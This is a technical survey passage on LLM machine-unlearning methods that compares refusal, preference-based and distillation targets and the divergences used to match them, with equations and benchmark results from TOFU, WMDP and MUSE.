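In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) draw the refusal $r$ at random from 100 templates. The loss can't fall below zero, so training can't reduce it without limit, as gradient ascent can with its objective. The loss doesn't use the true answer, so the trainer needs only questions and refusals. The WMDP forget set is plain text rather than questions, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o turn it into question-answer pairs before they trained refusals on it.

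NPO derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), which also uses a preferred answer. For unlearning, that is the refusal $r$, and the true answer $y$ is the rejected one. With $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

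The quantity $m$ is how much the refusal's log-probability has risen relative to the true answer's since training began. Each step pushes the refusal up and the true answer down with the same weight, $2/(1+e^{\beta m})$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as $m$ grows. If the ratio of the refusal's current probability to its original probability is held at 1, the loss becomes NPO. DPO needs the true answers and a frozen copy of the original model as well as the questions and refusals.

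In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) keep this loss but change the preferred answer. They object that a stock refusal is the same for every question and very unlike the model's original answers, so training has to change the weights drastically. Their method, AltPO, gives the original model each question with its true answer and asks it for a plausible answer with different facts. They sample five of these per question and add ordinary training on the retain set. Because the original model may include true facts in these answers, they also tried a base model that had not been trained on TOFU. Its answers worked about as well, with a forget quality of 0.71 compared with 0.74 for the original model's.

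### Why the old answer can survive

The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one, so if a refusal has probability 0.99, the true answer has at most 0.01. This doesn't show that the model has forgotten the true answer, because a single improbable token is enough to make a whole answer improbable. Suppose the true answer starts with "The" and the refusals start with "I". Training moves probability from "The" to "I" at the first position. But the refusal examples don't cover what comes after "The author's full name is", so given that text, the model may complete the name with as high a probability as before.

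This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that refusal training had little effect on the probability of the original answers. They average the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each computed given the true preceding tokens. In a 40-token answer, that average falls by at most 0.025 if the first token's probability drops to zero.

Each phrasing of a question has its own output distribution, and the sum-to-one rule applies to each separately. Whether a refusal carries over to a paraphrase therefore depends on how the network generalises. The TOFU paper (Maini et al.) warned that unlearning might change the outputs only around a particular phrasing, "creating a false promise of unlearning".

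As in ordinary training, the gradient of the refusal loss also shrinks toward zero once the model has learned the refusal. Training then stops lowering the probability of the true answer.

DPO explicitly lowers the probability of the true answer, but $m$ can grow just because the refusal becomes more likely. Suppose the original model gives a refusal a probability of $e^{-30}$ and training raises it to nearly 1. Then $m$ grows by about 30, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight drops to 0.09, even if the probability of the true answer hasn't changed.

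Mekala and colleagues tested whether it matters that training also lowers the probability of the true answers, using Llama-2-7B and 20 TOFU authors. Likelihood training on only the alternative answers, five per question, left the true answers largely in place, with a forget quality of about $10^{-15}$. A DPO-style loss without the true-answer term gave about $10^{-12}$, while full AltPO reached 0.74. Likelihood training combined with plain gradient ascent on the true answers gave 0.14, so the method of lowering their probability matters too.

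### Extraction strength went up

Wang and colleagues, who devised the G-effect, also used it to study substitution. They call their loss preference optimisation (PO), although it uses only the likelihood of a new answer, with no rejected answer. On Llama-2-7B with ten TOFU authors, PO removed knowledge only in the early steps. They found that continuing the same training might even help the model relearn what it had lost.

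They measured the end result with extraction strength. Take a question and its true answer of $T$ tokens. Give the model the question plus the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and let it continue by always choosing the most probable token. If $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ at which it completes the rest word for word, then

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}.$$

A score of 1 means that the model produces the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 means that no part of the answer is enough for it to produce the rest. A model that refuses the question but recites a 40-token answer when given the first token still scores 0.975, so the measure is well suited to detecting knowledge hidden by a refusal.

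It is sensitive to exact wording, though. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that an otherwise verbatim answer with one swapped name near the end can score the same as a response that is wrong from the first token. Even so, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend it because its scores before and after various attacks on the models were the most consistent of the metrics they compared. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, ranked it first of twelve metrics, partly on how well it separated models trained on the forget set from models that were not.

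On Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, with two authors to forget, substitution *raised* extraction strength on the forget set from 0.60 to 0.85. NPO brought it down to 0.09. The other settings went the same way:

| Model | Authors to forget | Forget set, before and after | Retained authors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Phi-1.5 | 10 | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
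| Phi-1.5 | 20 | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.32 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.56 |

(The last two rows have identical final scores to four decimal places in the paper, so one may be a copying error.) Scores on rephrased forget data also rose, from 0.16 to 0.37 for Phi-1.5 with two authors. Although every run included a retain term, the forget set became easier to extract and the retained authors harder, which is the opposite of what unlearning is meant to do. The argument about first tokens explains why the score need not fall, but it is less clear why it rose in all six settings.

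Dorna and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure on Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors. Their forgetting score, which combines extraction strength with three other measures, is 0 for the original model and 0.31 for one trained without the forget set. Refusal training reached 0.08, DPO with refusals 0.56 and AltPO 0.63. The last two methods, which lower the probability of the true answer, therefore do forget, but they score well above the model trained without the forget set. This may be partly because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based on forgetting and utility, with no penalty for overshooting.

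### When refusals spread

A model can also learn to refuse too much. Questions about a forgotten author look much like questions about a retained one, and Yuan and colleagues found that as the model stopped answering the first kind, its answers to the second got worse at nearly the same rate. The usual retain losses preserve the probability of the right answer. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity to protect, because refusal training barely changes it and instead makes refusals more likely on the retained questions.

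Their remedy is an answer-preservation (AP) term, which compares the right answer $y$ with a refusal $r$ on each retain-set question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; r\in D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Adding this to the refusal loss gives IDK+AP. The new term lowers the refusal and raises the right answer, both with weight

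$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \big(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_\theta(r \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, if the right answer has a probability of 0.9 and a refusal has a probability of 0.001, the weight is about 0.001 and the term has almost no effect. If the two probabilities become equal, the weight rises to 0.5. The term therefore protects the right answer more strongly as refusals become more likely.

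Yuan and colleagues tested unlearning on knowledge that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had. They chose 20 real people to forget, 20 others for the retain set and 20 more to test for spillover. On this last group, the original model's utility was 0.61. It fell to 0.53 with IDK+AP, and to 0.00 with refusal training plus an ordinary retain loss and with both versions of DPO. Their utility is a harmonic mean like TOFU's, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed on every measure. Plain refusal training lowered the score on school-level maths problems (GSM8K) by only about one point, but halved the score on the trivia test TriviaQA, from 51% to 25%. IDK+AP scored 34% on TriviaQA, so refusals still spread to short factual questions.

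The term also depends on having enough retain data. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 TOFU authors in each of nine successive rounds, the retain set shrank each time. By the end, the model could still answer questions about the remaining authors, but it had lost its general knowledge and its overall utility was close to zero. Adding unrelated instruction data to the retain set largely prevented this.

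Fan and colleagues got less favourable results for IDK+AP on WMDP, also with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It had the worst overall balance of forgetting and utility among their twelve methods, while DPO followed instructions and solved maths problems about as well as the original model. IDK+AP lost more utility partly in exchange for more forgetting, as its entailment score was 7%, compared with 24% for DPO. The retain data may also matter, because Fan and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, whereas Yuan and colleagues used questions about similar people, for which contrasting answers with refusals is most useful.

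Fan and colleagues suspected that the shape of the objective was the cause. The refusal loss is lowest only when the model gives all the probability to the fixed refusals, while DPO's loss falls whenever a refusal becomes more likely relative to the true answer, even if both remain unlikely. They call this a difference in sharpness. To test this explanation, they trained with DPO for a few epochs and then switched to IDK+AP. The model kept more of its utility, and unlearning stayed effective. Chat models are usually trained in the opposite order, on fixed answers first and then on preferences.

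The result fits Fan and colleagues' explanation that a preference eases the model into refusing. It would also fit if the model already refuses by the time IDK+AP begins, leaving the stricter loss little to change. Fan and colleagues tested one pair of methods and don't present the sequence as a general method.

### What a readable answer is worth

The best argument for substitution is that users see more sensible text. Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether answers to forget-set questions were sensible and consistent with the question. With 20 authors forgotten, AltPO scored 0.86 and DPO with refusals scored 0.65. NPO scored 0.20 in the main comparison and 0.52 in a second table. AltPO's remaining faults were mostly small changes to people's names. Writing nonsense only about certain people also reveals whom the developer tried to remove.

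A readable answer may still be false. AltPO trains a model to state invented facts about someone, which Yuan and colleagues consider a legal risk. Readers may believe and repeat the inventions, and the person who asked to be forgotten may then have to publish the truth to correct them. The same objection applies to a retrained model, the usual standard for unlearning. GPT-4o judged 74% of such a model's answers about the forgotten TOFU authors to be hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues would rather have the model answer "I don't know" or avoid the subject. To make it avoid the subject, they propose a distribution-based objective that flattens its predictions. But refusals can be dishonest if the model still contains the knowledge.

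Mekala and colleagues accept the risk of misinformation and try to limit it by training on several conflicting answers, so that the model gives none of them a high probability. A separate filter could then block low-confidence output. The average probability the model gave its own answers fell from 0.87 with one alternative per question to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. Forget quality rose from 0.06 with one alternative to 0.74 with five, but dropped to 0.25 with ten.

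## What should the output distribution be after unlearning?

AltPO spreads probability over several conflicting answers by training on each of them. A distribution-based objective sets the target probabilities directly at every position in a forget-set text. Most methods use distillation, in which a frozen "teacher", usually an altered copy of the original model, provides the target distribution for the "student", the model being trained.

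Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, gave an early argument for choosing a target distribution instead of only lowering the probability of the original text. Llama-2 completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "Ron" or "Hermione" almost every time. If training only lowers the probability of "Ron", the most likely token becomes "Hermione". In a scene where Harry introduces himself, lowering the probability of "Harry" after "my name is" damages the model's understanding of an ordinary English phrase. They therefore ask what a model that had never read the books would predict at every position. Nearly all the targets below are estimates of that prediction.

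### Flattening everything or lowering one token

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Ron", "Hermione" and "Tom", and the forget set contains the sentence "Harry's best friend is Ron". For the last word, the original model gives the three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The simplest target gives every token the same probability, here 0.33. Yuan and colleagues use it because a model with random weights guesses in roughly this way and has nothing to leak. With $K$ tokens in the vocabulary and $u$ for the uniform distribution, their loss at each position is

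$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, u) = \log K - H(p_\theta), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all tokens are equally likely, hence the name maximum entropy. The loss can't fall below zero, and computing it doesn't require a teacher. Yuan and colleagues apply the loss to the question tokens as well as the answer tokens.

Combined with a retain loss, maximum entropy did well in their test with 20 real people. Utility on similar people fell from 0.61 to 0.49, compared with 0.21 for NPO with the same retain loss. The TriviaQA score fell from 51% to 49%, while NPO reduced it to zero. However, in *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025) found that maximum entropy forgot noticeably less than their own method on the news half of MUSE, at a similar level of utility.

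The uniform target deliberately differs from the output of a model that never saw the data. Such a model would still predict a place or a year after "was born in", unlike a model with random weights, which has learned no English. The uniform target makes a place name and a closing bracket equally likely, so only the retain loss can keep the place name more likely.

UNDIAL changes less. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, take the original model's logits $z$ and subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the true token $y$:

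$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(z - \gamma\, e_y),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 5$, the logits in the example become $-1$, 2 and 1, and the target is 0.04 for "Ron", 0.71 for "Hermione" and 0.26 for "Tom". "Hermione" is still 2.7 times as likely as "Tom", a ratio that the uniform target erases. Preserving these ratios helps when they reflect ordinary language. Here it promotes another fact from the books, which is exactly the problem that Eldan and Russinovich described.

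The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on how well the model has memorised the text. Setting $\gamma = 5$ divides the odds of the true token by about 148. That reduces a probability of 0.84 to 0.04, but a probability of 0.999 only to 0.87, so the best-memorised tokens can remain the most likely ones in the target. A very large $\gamma$ removes the true token completely, and raising it further changes nothing. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, the score for overlap between its continuations and memorised text fell from 0.20 to 0.11 at $\gamma = 3$, 0.02 at $\gamma = 10$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 30$. A measure of how closely the model's writing resembles human text fell from 0.72 to 0.67, 0.45 and 0.44 at the same settings.

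Because the target stays fixed, training can converge. Dong and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the unlearned model and MUSE's reference models. Under UNDIAL it levelled off, while under NPO it barely changed for a while, improved briefly and then got much worse. However, UNDIAL lowers the probability of the true token at every position, even for words like "of" that any model would predict. A variant that applies the loss only to nouns and names achieved a better balance of forgetting and text quality.

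Vasilev and colleagues avoid choosing $\gamma$ in their method, Unilogit, by setting the true token's probability to exactly $1/K$ and keeping the ratios among the others. In the example, this gives 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. In Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the true token would get about 0.00003. They also rebuild the target from the current model at every step, assuming that this model is getting steadily closer to a retrained one.

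Rebuilding the target has a consequence that they don't discuss. The target always has the same ratios among the other tokens as the model itself, so those tokens drop out of the comparison. If $p$ is the model's current probability for the true token, their divergence reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = p\log(Kp) + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-1/K}.$$

Because the loss depends only on $p$, Unilogit behaves like gradient ascent that stops at $1/K$, and its forget loss doesn't control where the removed probability goes. Unilogit is therefore text-based by the same criterion as NPO. Consistent with this, the Unilogit paper reports that plain gradient ascent came close to Unilogit on RWKU in runs where gradient ascent had not yet damaged the model.

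### Predictions about somebody else

Lowering the probability of one token can't remove related facts, such as those about Hermione. Eldan and Russinovich instead had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the Harry Potter books and a generic replacement for each, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The original model's predictions on the altered passage become the student's training targets for the unaltered one. The student thus learns to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as the original model would continue one about an unknown Jon.

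This creates inconsistencies, since the student may learn that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To limit them, Eldan and Russinovich leave repeated names out of the loss and lower the logits of replacement names that have already appeared. They also fine-tune a second copy of the model on the books, which makes its predictions lean even more towards Harry Potter. If $z_{\text{swap}}$ are the original's logits on the altered text and $z_{\text{more}}$ are the second copy's logits on the unaltered text, the combined prediction is

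$$z_{\text{generic}} = z_{\text{swap}} - \alpha \max(0,\; z_{\text{more}} - z_{\text{swap}}), \qquad \alpha = 5.$$

The formula penalises tokens that the second copy scores higher than the original does on the altered text. Without the name changes, the method failed on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. It could remove as much familiarity with the books without the second copy, but scores on general benchmarks then fell further.

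Eldan and Russinovich train only on this distribution's most likely token at each position, using it as an ordinary training label. Qiu and colleagues class the method as distribution-based because of how it builds the target, but it trains with the standard next-token loss on machine-made text. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, and that of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

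Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, train on the full distribution and average it over 20 replacement names:

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_0^{(i)}(v \mid x), \qquad N = 20.$$

To get $p_0^{(i)}$, they put the $i$-th replacement name into the text and prompt the original model to use its knowledge of that person. They then move any probability on the replacement name back to the original name, so the student doesn't switch names halfway through. The method and their test set of people from Wikipedia are both called WPU.

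They justify the average with a causal argument. Each replacement stands for a world in which the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach led someone else's life. Averaging over many such worlds leaves the part of the prediction that follows from the sentence itself, without the facts of his actual life. Because the method replaces only his name, the student can keep what his Wikipedia page says about other things, such as the town where he was born.

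Using more replacement names makes the target distribution flatter, and responses like "I don't know" emerge. The student then declined over 90% of questions about the forgotten people, although it had trained only on Wikipedia pages. But on TOFU, a single replacement name brought the student closer to the retrained model, which makes more confident predictions about authors it has never seen. The right target therefore depends on whether a developer wants fewer invented facts or a closer match to retraining.

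All this relies on names that can be replaced. Eldan and Russinovich doubt that their method would extend easily to non-fiction, where much of the content is ideas.

### Subtracting what more training adds

Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, drop the replacement names and keep the second copy. With $z$ for the original's logits and $z_{\text{more}}$ for those of a copy trained further on the forget set, their target is

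$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z - \alpha\max(0,\; z_{\text{more}} - z)\big).$$

Suppose the extra training raises the logit of "Ron" from 4 to 5 and that of "Hermione" from 2 to 2.5, and leaves "Tom" at 1. With $\alpha = 5$, the adjusted logits are $-1$, $-0.5$ and 1, and the target probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Unlike UNDIAL, this method lowers the logits of both names from the books.

The formula can also go wrong. If the second copy has learned that "Hermione" fits a particular scene better, its logit for "Ron" may fall to 3.5 while its logit for "Hermione" rises to 3. The formula then leaves the logit for "Ron" unchanged and greatly lowers the one for "Hermione", so the target probability of "Ron" rises from 0.84 to 0.95. Eldan and Russinovich had already warned of such cases. They also noted that when the original model is already almost certain of a completion, more training hardly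 changes its logits, so the difference carries little information.

This may be why RKLD's teacher is a poor unlearned model. On TOFU it had low forget quality and low utility, and it did especially badly on paraphrased answers. Yet with 20 authors to forget, the student trained on its predictions was the only model to reach a forget quality above 0.05 without retain data. A teacher only has to give useful targets on the forget texts, and the student does not have to copy its faults on other texts. Dong and colleagues point out that the second copy is also a liability because it contains the material the developer wants to remove.

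### A teacher that plays the novice

A prompt can replace the second copy. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, give the original model each forget-set passage in three versions: alone, after a line such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and after a line that attributes it to a novice. Their method, ELM, combines the three predictions:

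$$q(v \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(v \mid x)\left(\frac{p_0(v \mid \text{novice}, x)}{p_0(v \mid \text{expert}, x)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

In logits, this is $z + \eta\,(z_{\text{novice}} - z_{\text{expert}})$. If a token's logit is 2 higher under the "expert" prompt than under the "novice" prompt and $\eta = 2.5$, its logit falls by 5, as in the UNDIAL example. UNDIAL, RKLD and ELM all apply a correction to the original model's logits. UNDIAL gets the correction from the forget text, RKLD from extra training, and ELM from a pair of prompts.

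The formula comes from treating the language model as a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the ratio measures how strongly the next token suggests that a novice, and not an expert, wrote the passage. ELM can therefore target a whole field of knowledge without a list of names, but it depends on how well the model can distinguish novice from expert writing. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues also had to train on text generated from the target distribution to keep the student's writing coherent. Larger models didn't need this, which the researchers suggest is because larger models classify text more precisely. With this target, ELM brought WMDP scores close to chance.

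*DUET* (2026) uses a single prompt $c$, placed before each question, and matches logits directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in \mathrm{Top}\text{-}K} \mathrm{Huber}\big(z_\theta(v \mid x) - z_0(v \mid c, x)\big).$$

The student sees only the question $x$. The Huber loss is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, and $K$ here is the number of top-ranked teacher tokens compared. Training applies the same loss to a mix of forget and retain questions, so it needs neither true answers nor a separate retain term. However, DUET compares logits only at the first position of the answer, so, as with refusals, the rest of the true answer may remain likely once a user supplies its opening words.

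Restricting the loss to the tokens the teacher scores highest creates another problem, because the true answer may not be among them. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) adds the student's top tokens to the comparison, so that the student's score for a token it still ranks highly moves towards the teacher's lower score.

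*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) instead alters the teacher's internal calculation. Its method, ASU, raises a temperature in each layer to even out the attention weights, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. This increases the teacher's prediction error more on factual tokens than on function words, so its output becomes vague about facts before it becomes ungrammatical.

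| Method | Extra model or predictions | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | none | retain texts in practice |
| UNDIAL | original model | none |
| Who's Harry Potter | original model and a copy trained further on the forget set | dictionary of replacement terms |
| WPU | original model | replacement names and a prompt for each |
| RKLD | original model and a copy trained further on the forget set | none |
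| ELM | original model | two prompts and retain texts |
| DUET | original model with a prompt | retain questions, but no answers |

### Judging a target when the right one is unknown

Without a retrained model to copy, any target distribution is a guess, and proposed targets differ even on whether the model should be confident. Even a retrained model is an imperfect reference. Yuan and colleagues found that the answers of TOFU's reference model still had a ROUGE score of 0.41 against the true answers. Some of that overlap probably comes from repeating the question's wording, so overlap alone doesn't show that a target leaks the forgotten information.

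Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multi-Modal LLM Unlearning*, judge targets by how much private information they contain and how far they shift from the original model's predictions. They can measure both without a retrained model. Their experiments use models that read both images and text, and profiles of invented people that combine a face with private facts. To check a target for private information, they take a model that has never seen the profiles, train it on the target distributions for the forget set, and test it on the facts. Any facts it learns must have been in the target. They measure distribution shift as $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$, where $q$ is the target and $p_0$ is the original model's predicted distribution.

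Targets from UNDIAL and ASU stayed fairly close to the original but still contained a lot of private information. Refusals contained little but were far from anything the original would have written. The unlearned models differed accordingly. On Gemma4-E4B, the table gives the share of text questions that each model answered with the true private fact:

| Target | Facts to forget | Facts to retain |
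|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79% | 81% |
| UNDIAL | 40% | 74% |
| ASU | 30% | 63% |
| Refusal | 1% | 51% |
| FPD | 7% | 63% |

When Gu and colleagues raised UNDIAL's $\gamma$ from 4 to 22, the model still gave 30% of the facts it should have forgotten, while its score on the retained facts fell from 78% to 59%. Subtracting 22 from the true token's logit divides its odds by more than three billion, so the target distribution gave that token almost no probability. The remaining leak may have come from close alternatives. In one sample, the fact to forget was "Quantum Research Analyst", and the UNDIAL model answered with the same words in lower case. Lowering the logit of a capitalised token would cause this if the lower-case version were the next most likely.

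Gu and colleagues also varied the strength of UNDIAL and ASU. Forgetting tended to be better when the target contained less private information, and utility tended to be lower when the shift was larger. But a stronger setting changes both properties, so we can't tell from these runs which property caused which result.

Their own method, FPD, provides a cleaner test. It switches off the strongest activations at names and image tokens in the teacher's feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that many researchers believe store facts. It then restores the original logits at the positions of names in the answer. When this last step was removed on Qwen3.5-9B, private information in the target changed little, from 8% to 4%, but the shift rose from 2.6 to 10.1 and the score on retained facts fell from 66% to 61%. This supports the view that the shift itself causes some of the damage.

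A retrained model's predictions on the forget set also differ from the original's, so the best shift is above zero by an unknown amount, and shift doesn't measure error. Neither property shows whether an answer is true. For example, when asked for the quantum research analyst's profession, the FPD model replied that the person was a wildlife conservationist.

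## Does it matter how distance to the target is measured?

Two methods with the same target distribution can produce different models if they measure distance to the target differently. The standard measures are zero only when the two distributions are equal, so a model that matched its target perfectly would minimize all of them. Unlearning rarely produces a perfect match, because training is short and the retain loss often conflicts with the forget loss, so the choice of measure affects which mismatches remain.

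### Covering the target or concentrating on its peak

Let $q$ be the target and $p$ the model's output distribution. The KL divergence has two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each token by its probability under the target. It is large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that the target makes likely, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover the whole target. Reverse KL weights each token by the model's own probability. It is large when the model puts probability where the target has almost none, so minimizing it pushes the model to concentrate on the target's peak. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate large ones, illustrates this with a target with two peaks. A model too simple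 to copy both peaks spreads its probability over them under forward KL and fits just one under reverse KL.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes it as a possible compromise between covering and peak-seeking.

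Suppose the model and the target differ only in how they divide probability between one token and all the others. The table gives the loss for two opposite errors.

| Measure | Model gives the token 0.2, target one in a million | Target gives the token 0.2, model one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| Reverse KL | 2.26 | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first error is incomplete forgetting, which reverse KL penalizes ten times as much as forward KL does. The second is losing an alternative that the model should have kept.

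The differences between these distance measures shrink as the model approaches its target. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), which trains models to work with a smaller memory of earlier tokens, notes that both directions of KL have the same leading-order gradient near the target. The Jensen-Shannon gradient there is a quarter as large. The direction of KL should therefore matter little for a retain loss that compares the model with the original, since the two start out identical. It may matter more for a forget loss, which usually starts far from its target.

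### Reverse KL when the target is only partly right

RKLD uses reverse KL to lower the logits that extra training on the forget set would raise. Wang and colleagues compared it with forward KL, using the same teacher. On TOFU, when the model had to forget two authors, forget quality was 0.97 with reverse KL and 0.48 with forward KL. With ten authors it was 0.79 and 0.00003, and with twenty it was 0.52 and about $10^{-8}$. After unlearning twenty authors, the average probability of the true answers was 0.04 with reverse KL but still 0.26 with forward KL.

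This difference was mostly absent from the models' written answers, which had ROUGE scores of 0.33 and 0.32. It appeared in the most likely completions of a sentence about where the invented author Hina Ameen was born. The true answer, Karachi, ranked third for the forward-KL model. The reverse-KL model's five most likely completions were all other Pakistani cities.

The gradients help explain the result. If the target gives a token a probability of one in a million and the model still gives it 0.01, the gradient pushing its logit down is 0.01 under forward KL and about 0.09 under reverse KL, so forgetting continues for longer with reverse KL. Wang and colleagues add that some of the teacher's high probabilities mean little, because the softmax redistributes the removed probability to other tokens. Reverse KL puts less pressure on the student to copy these accidental peaks.

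In ordinary distillation, forward KL can do better than reverse KL, the opposite of the ranking in Wang and colleagues' unlearning comparison. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a student of 546 million parameters, trained on a teacher of 1.82 billion, had a prediction loss of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The teacher's whole distribution is worth copying in that setting, whereas RKLD's teacher is a better guide to what the student should avoid than to what it should write instead. Wang and colleagues' comparison covers only forgetting, so it doesn't show how each direction of KL affects utility.

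Maximum entropy also uses reverse KL, but towards a uniform target. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon both become equivalent to forward KL as the teacher's distribution flattens. The direction of the KL divergence should therefore matter less for uniform targets than for RKLD's sharply altered ones.

### FLAT and the wider family

All these measures are f-divergences, which have the form

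$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v Q(v)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives one direction of KL, $f(t)=-\log t$ gives the other, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence.

FLAT (Forget data only Loss AdjustmenT) builds a loss from this family without retain data or a frozen original model. For each forget-set question $x$ it takes the true answer $y_f$ and a template answer $y_e$, such as a refusal. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the loss as

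$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FLAT}} = -g^*\big(P(x,y_e;\theta)\big) + f^*\big(g^*(P(x,y_f;\theta))\big).$$

Here $P$ is the average probability that the model gives to an answer's tokens, and $f^*(u)=\sup_t\,(ut-f(t))$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The formula comes from an identity that expresses an f-divergence as the maximum, over functions $g$, of the average of $g$ under the first distribution minus the average of $f^*(g)$ under the second. The function $g^*$ attains this maximum.

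Minimising the loss makes the template answer more likely and the true answer less likely. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) explains that the chosen divergence also sets the weights of the two parts of the loss, so the developer does not have to tune them.

FLAT thus uses a divergence to separate two answers, whereas RKLD uses one to bring the model closer to a target. FLAT's loss depends only on the probabilities of two given texts, so it is text-based by the same criterion as NPO. FLAT resembles DPO but does not use the original model. It also has no retain loss, so it does not directly protect against refusals spreading to questions outside the forget set.

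### A gentler start with Jensen-Shannon

A fixed refusal is a one-hot target, so reverse KL can't be used and forward KL becomes ordinary refusal training. Jensen-Shannon divergence also works with such a target, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both the forget and retain losses of a method called JensUn. The forget loss compares the model's output with the words "No idea", repeated to match the length of the true answer. The retain loss compares the current model's full output distribution with the original model's at every token of the retain-set answers.

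Their argument for it is a lemma about the first steps of training. Let $p$ now be the probability that the model gives to the refusal token $k$ at one position. The forward KL loss is $-\log p$, and the Jensen-Shannon loss works out to

$$\mathrm{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac12\big[p\log p-(1+p)\log(1+p)\big].$$

Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are $-\tfrac1p$ and $-\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1+p}{p}$. To get the gradient for each logit, multiply these by the softmax derivatives, $\partial p/\partial z_k=p(1-p)$ for the refusal token and $\partial p/\partial z_v=-p\,p_v$ for every other token. The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p$, so the absolute values of the gradient sum to

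$$\|\nabla_z \mathrm{KL}\|_1 = 2(1-p), \qquad \|\nabla_z \mathrm{JS}\|_1 = p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}.$$

| Current probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | Jensen-Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

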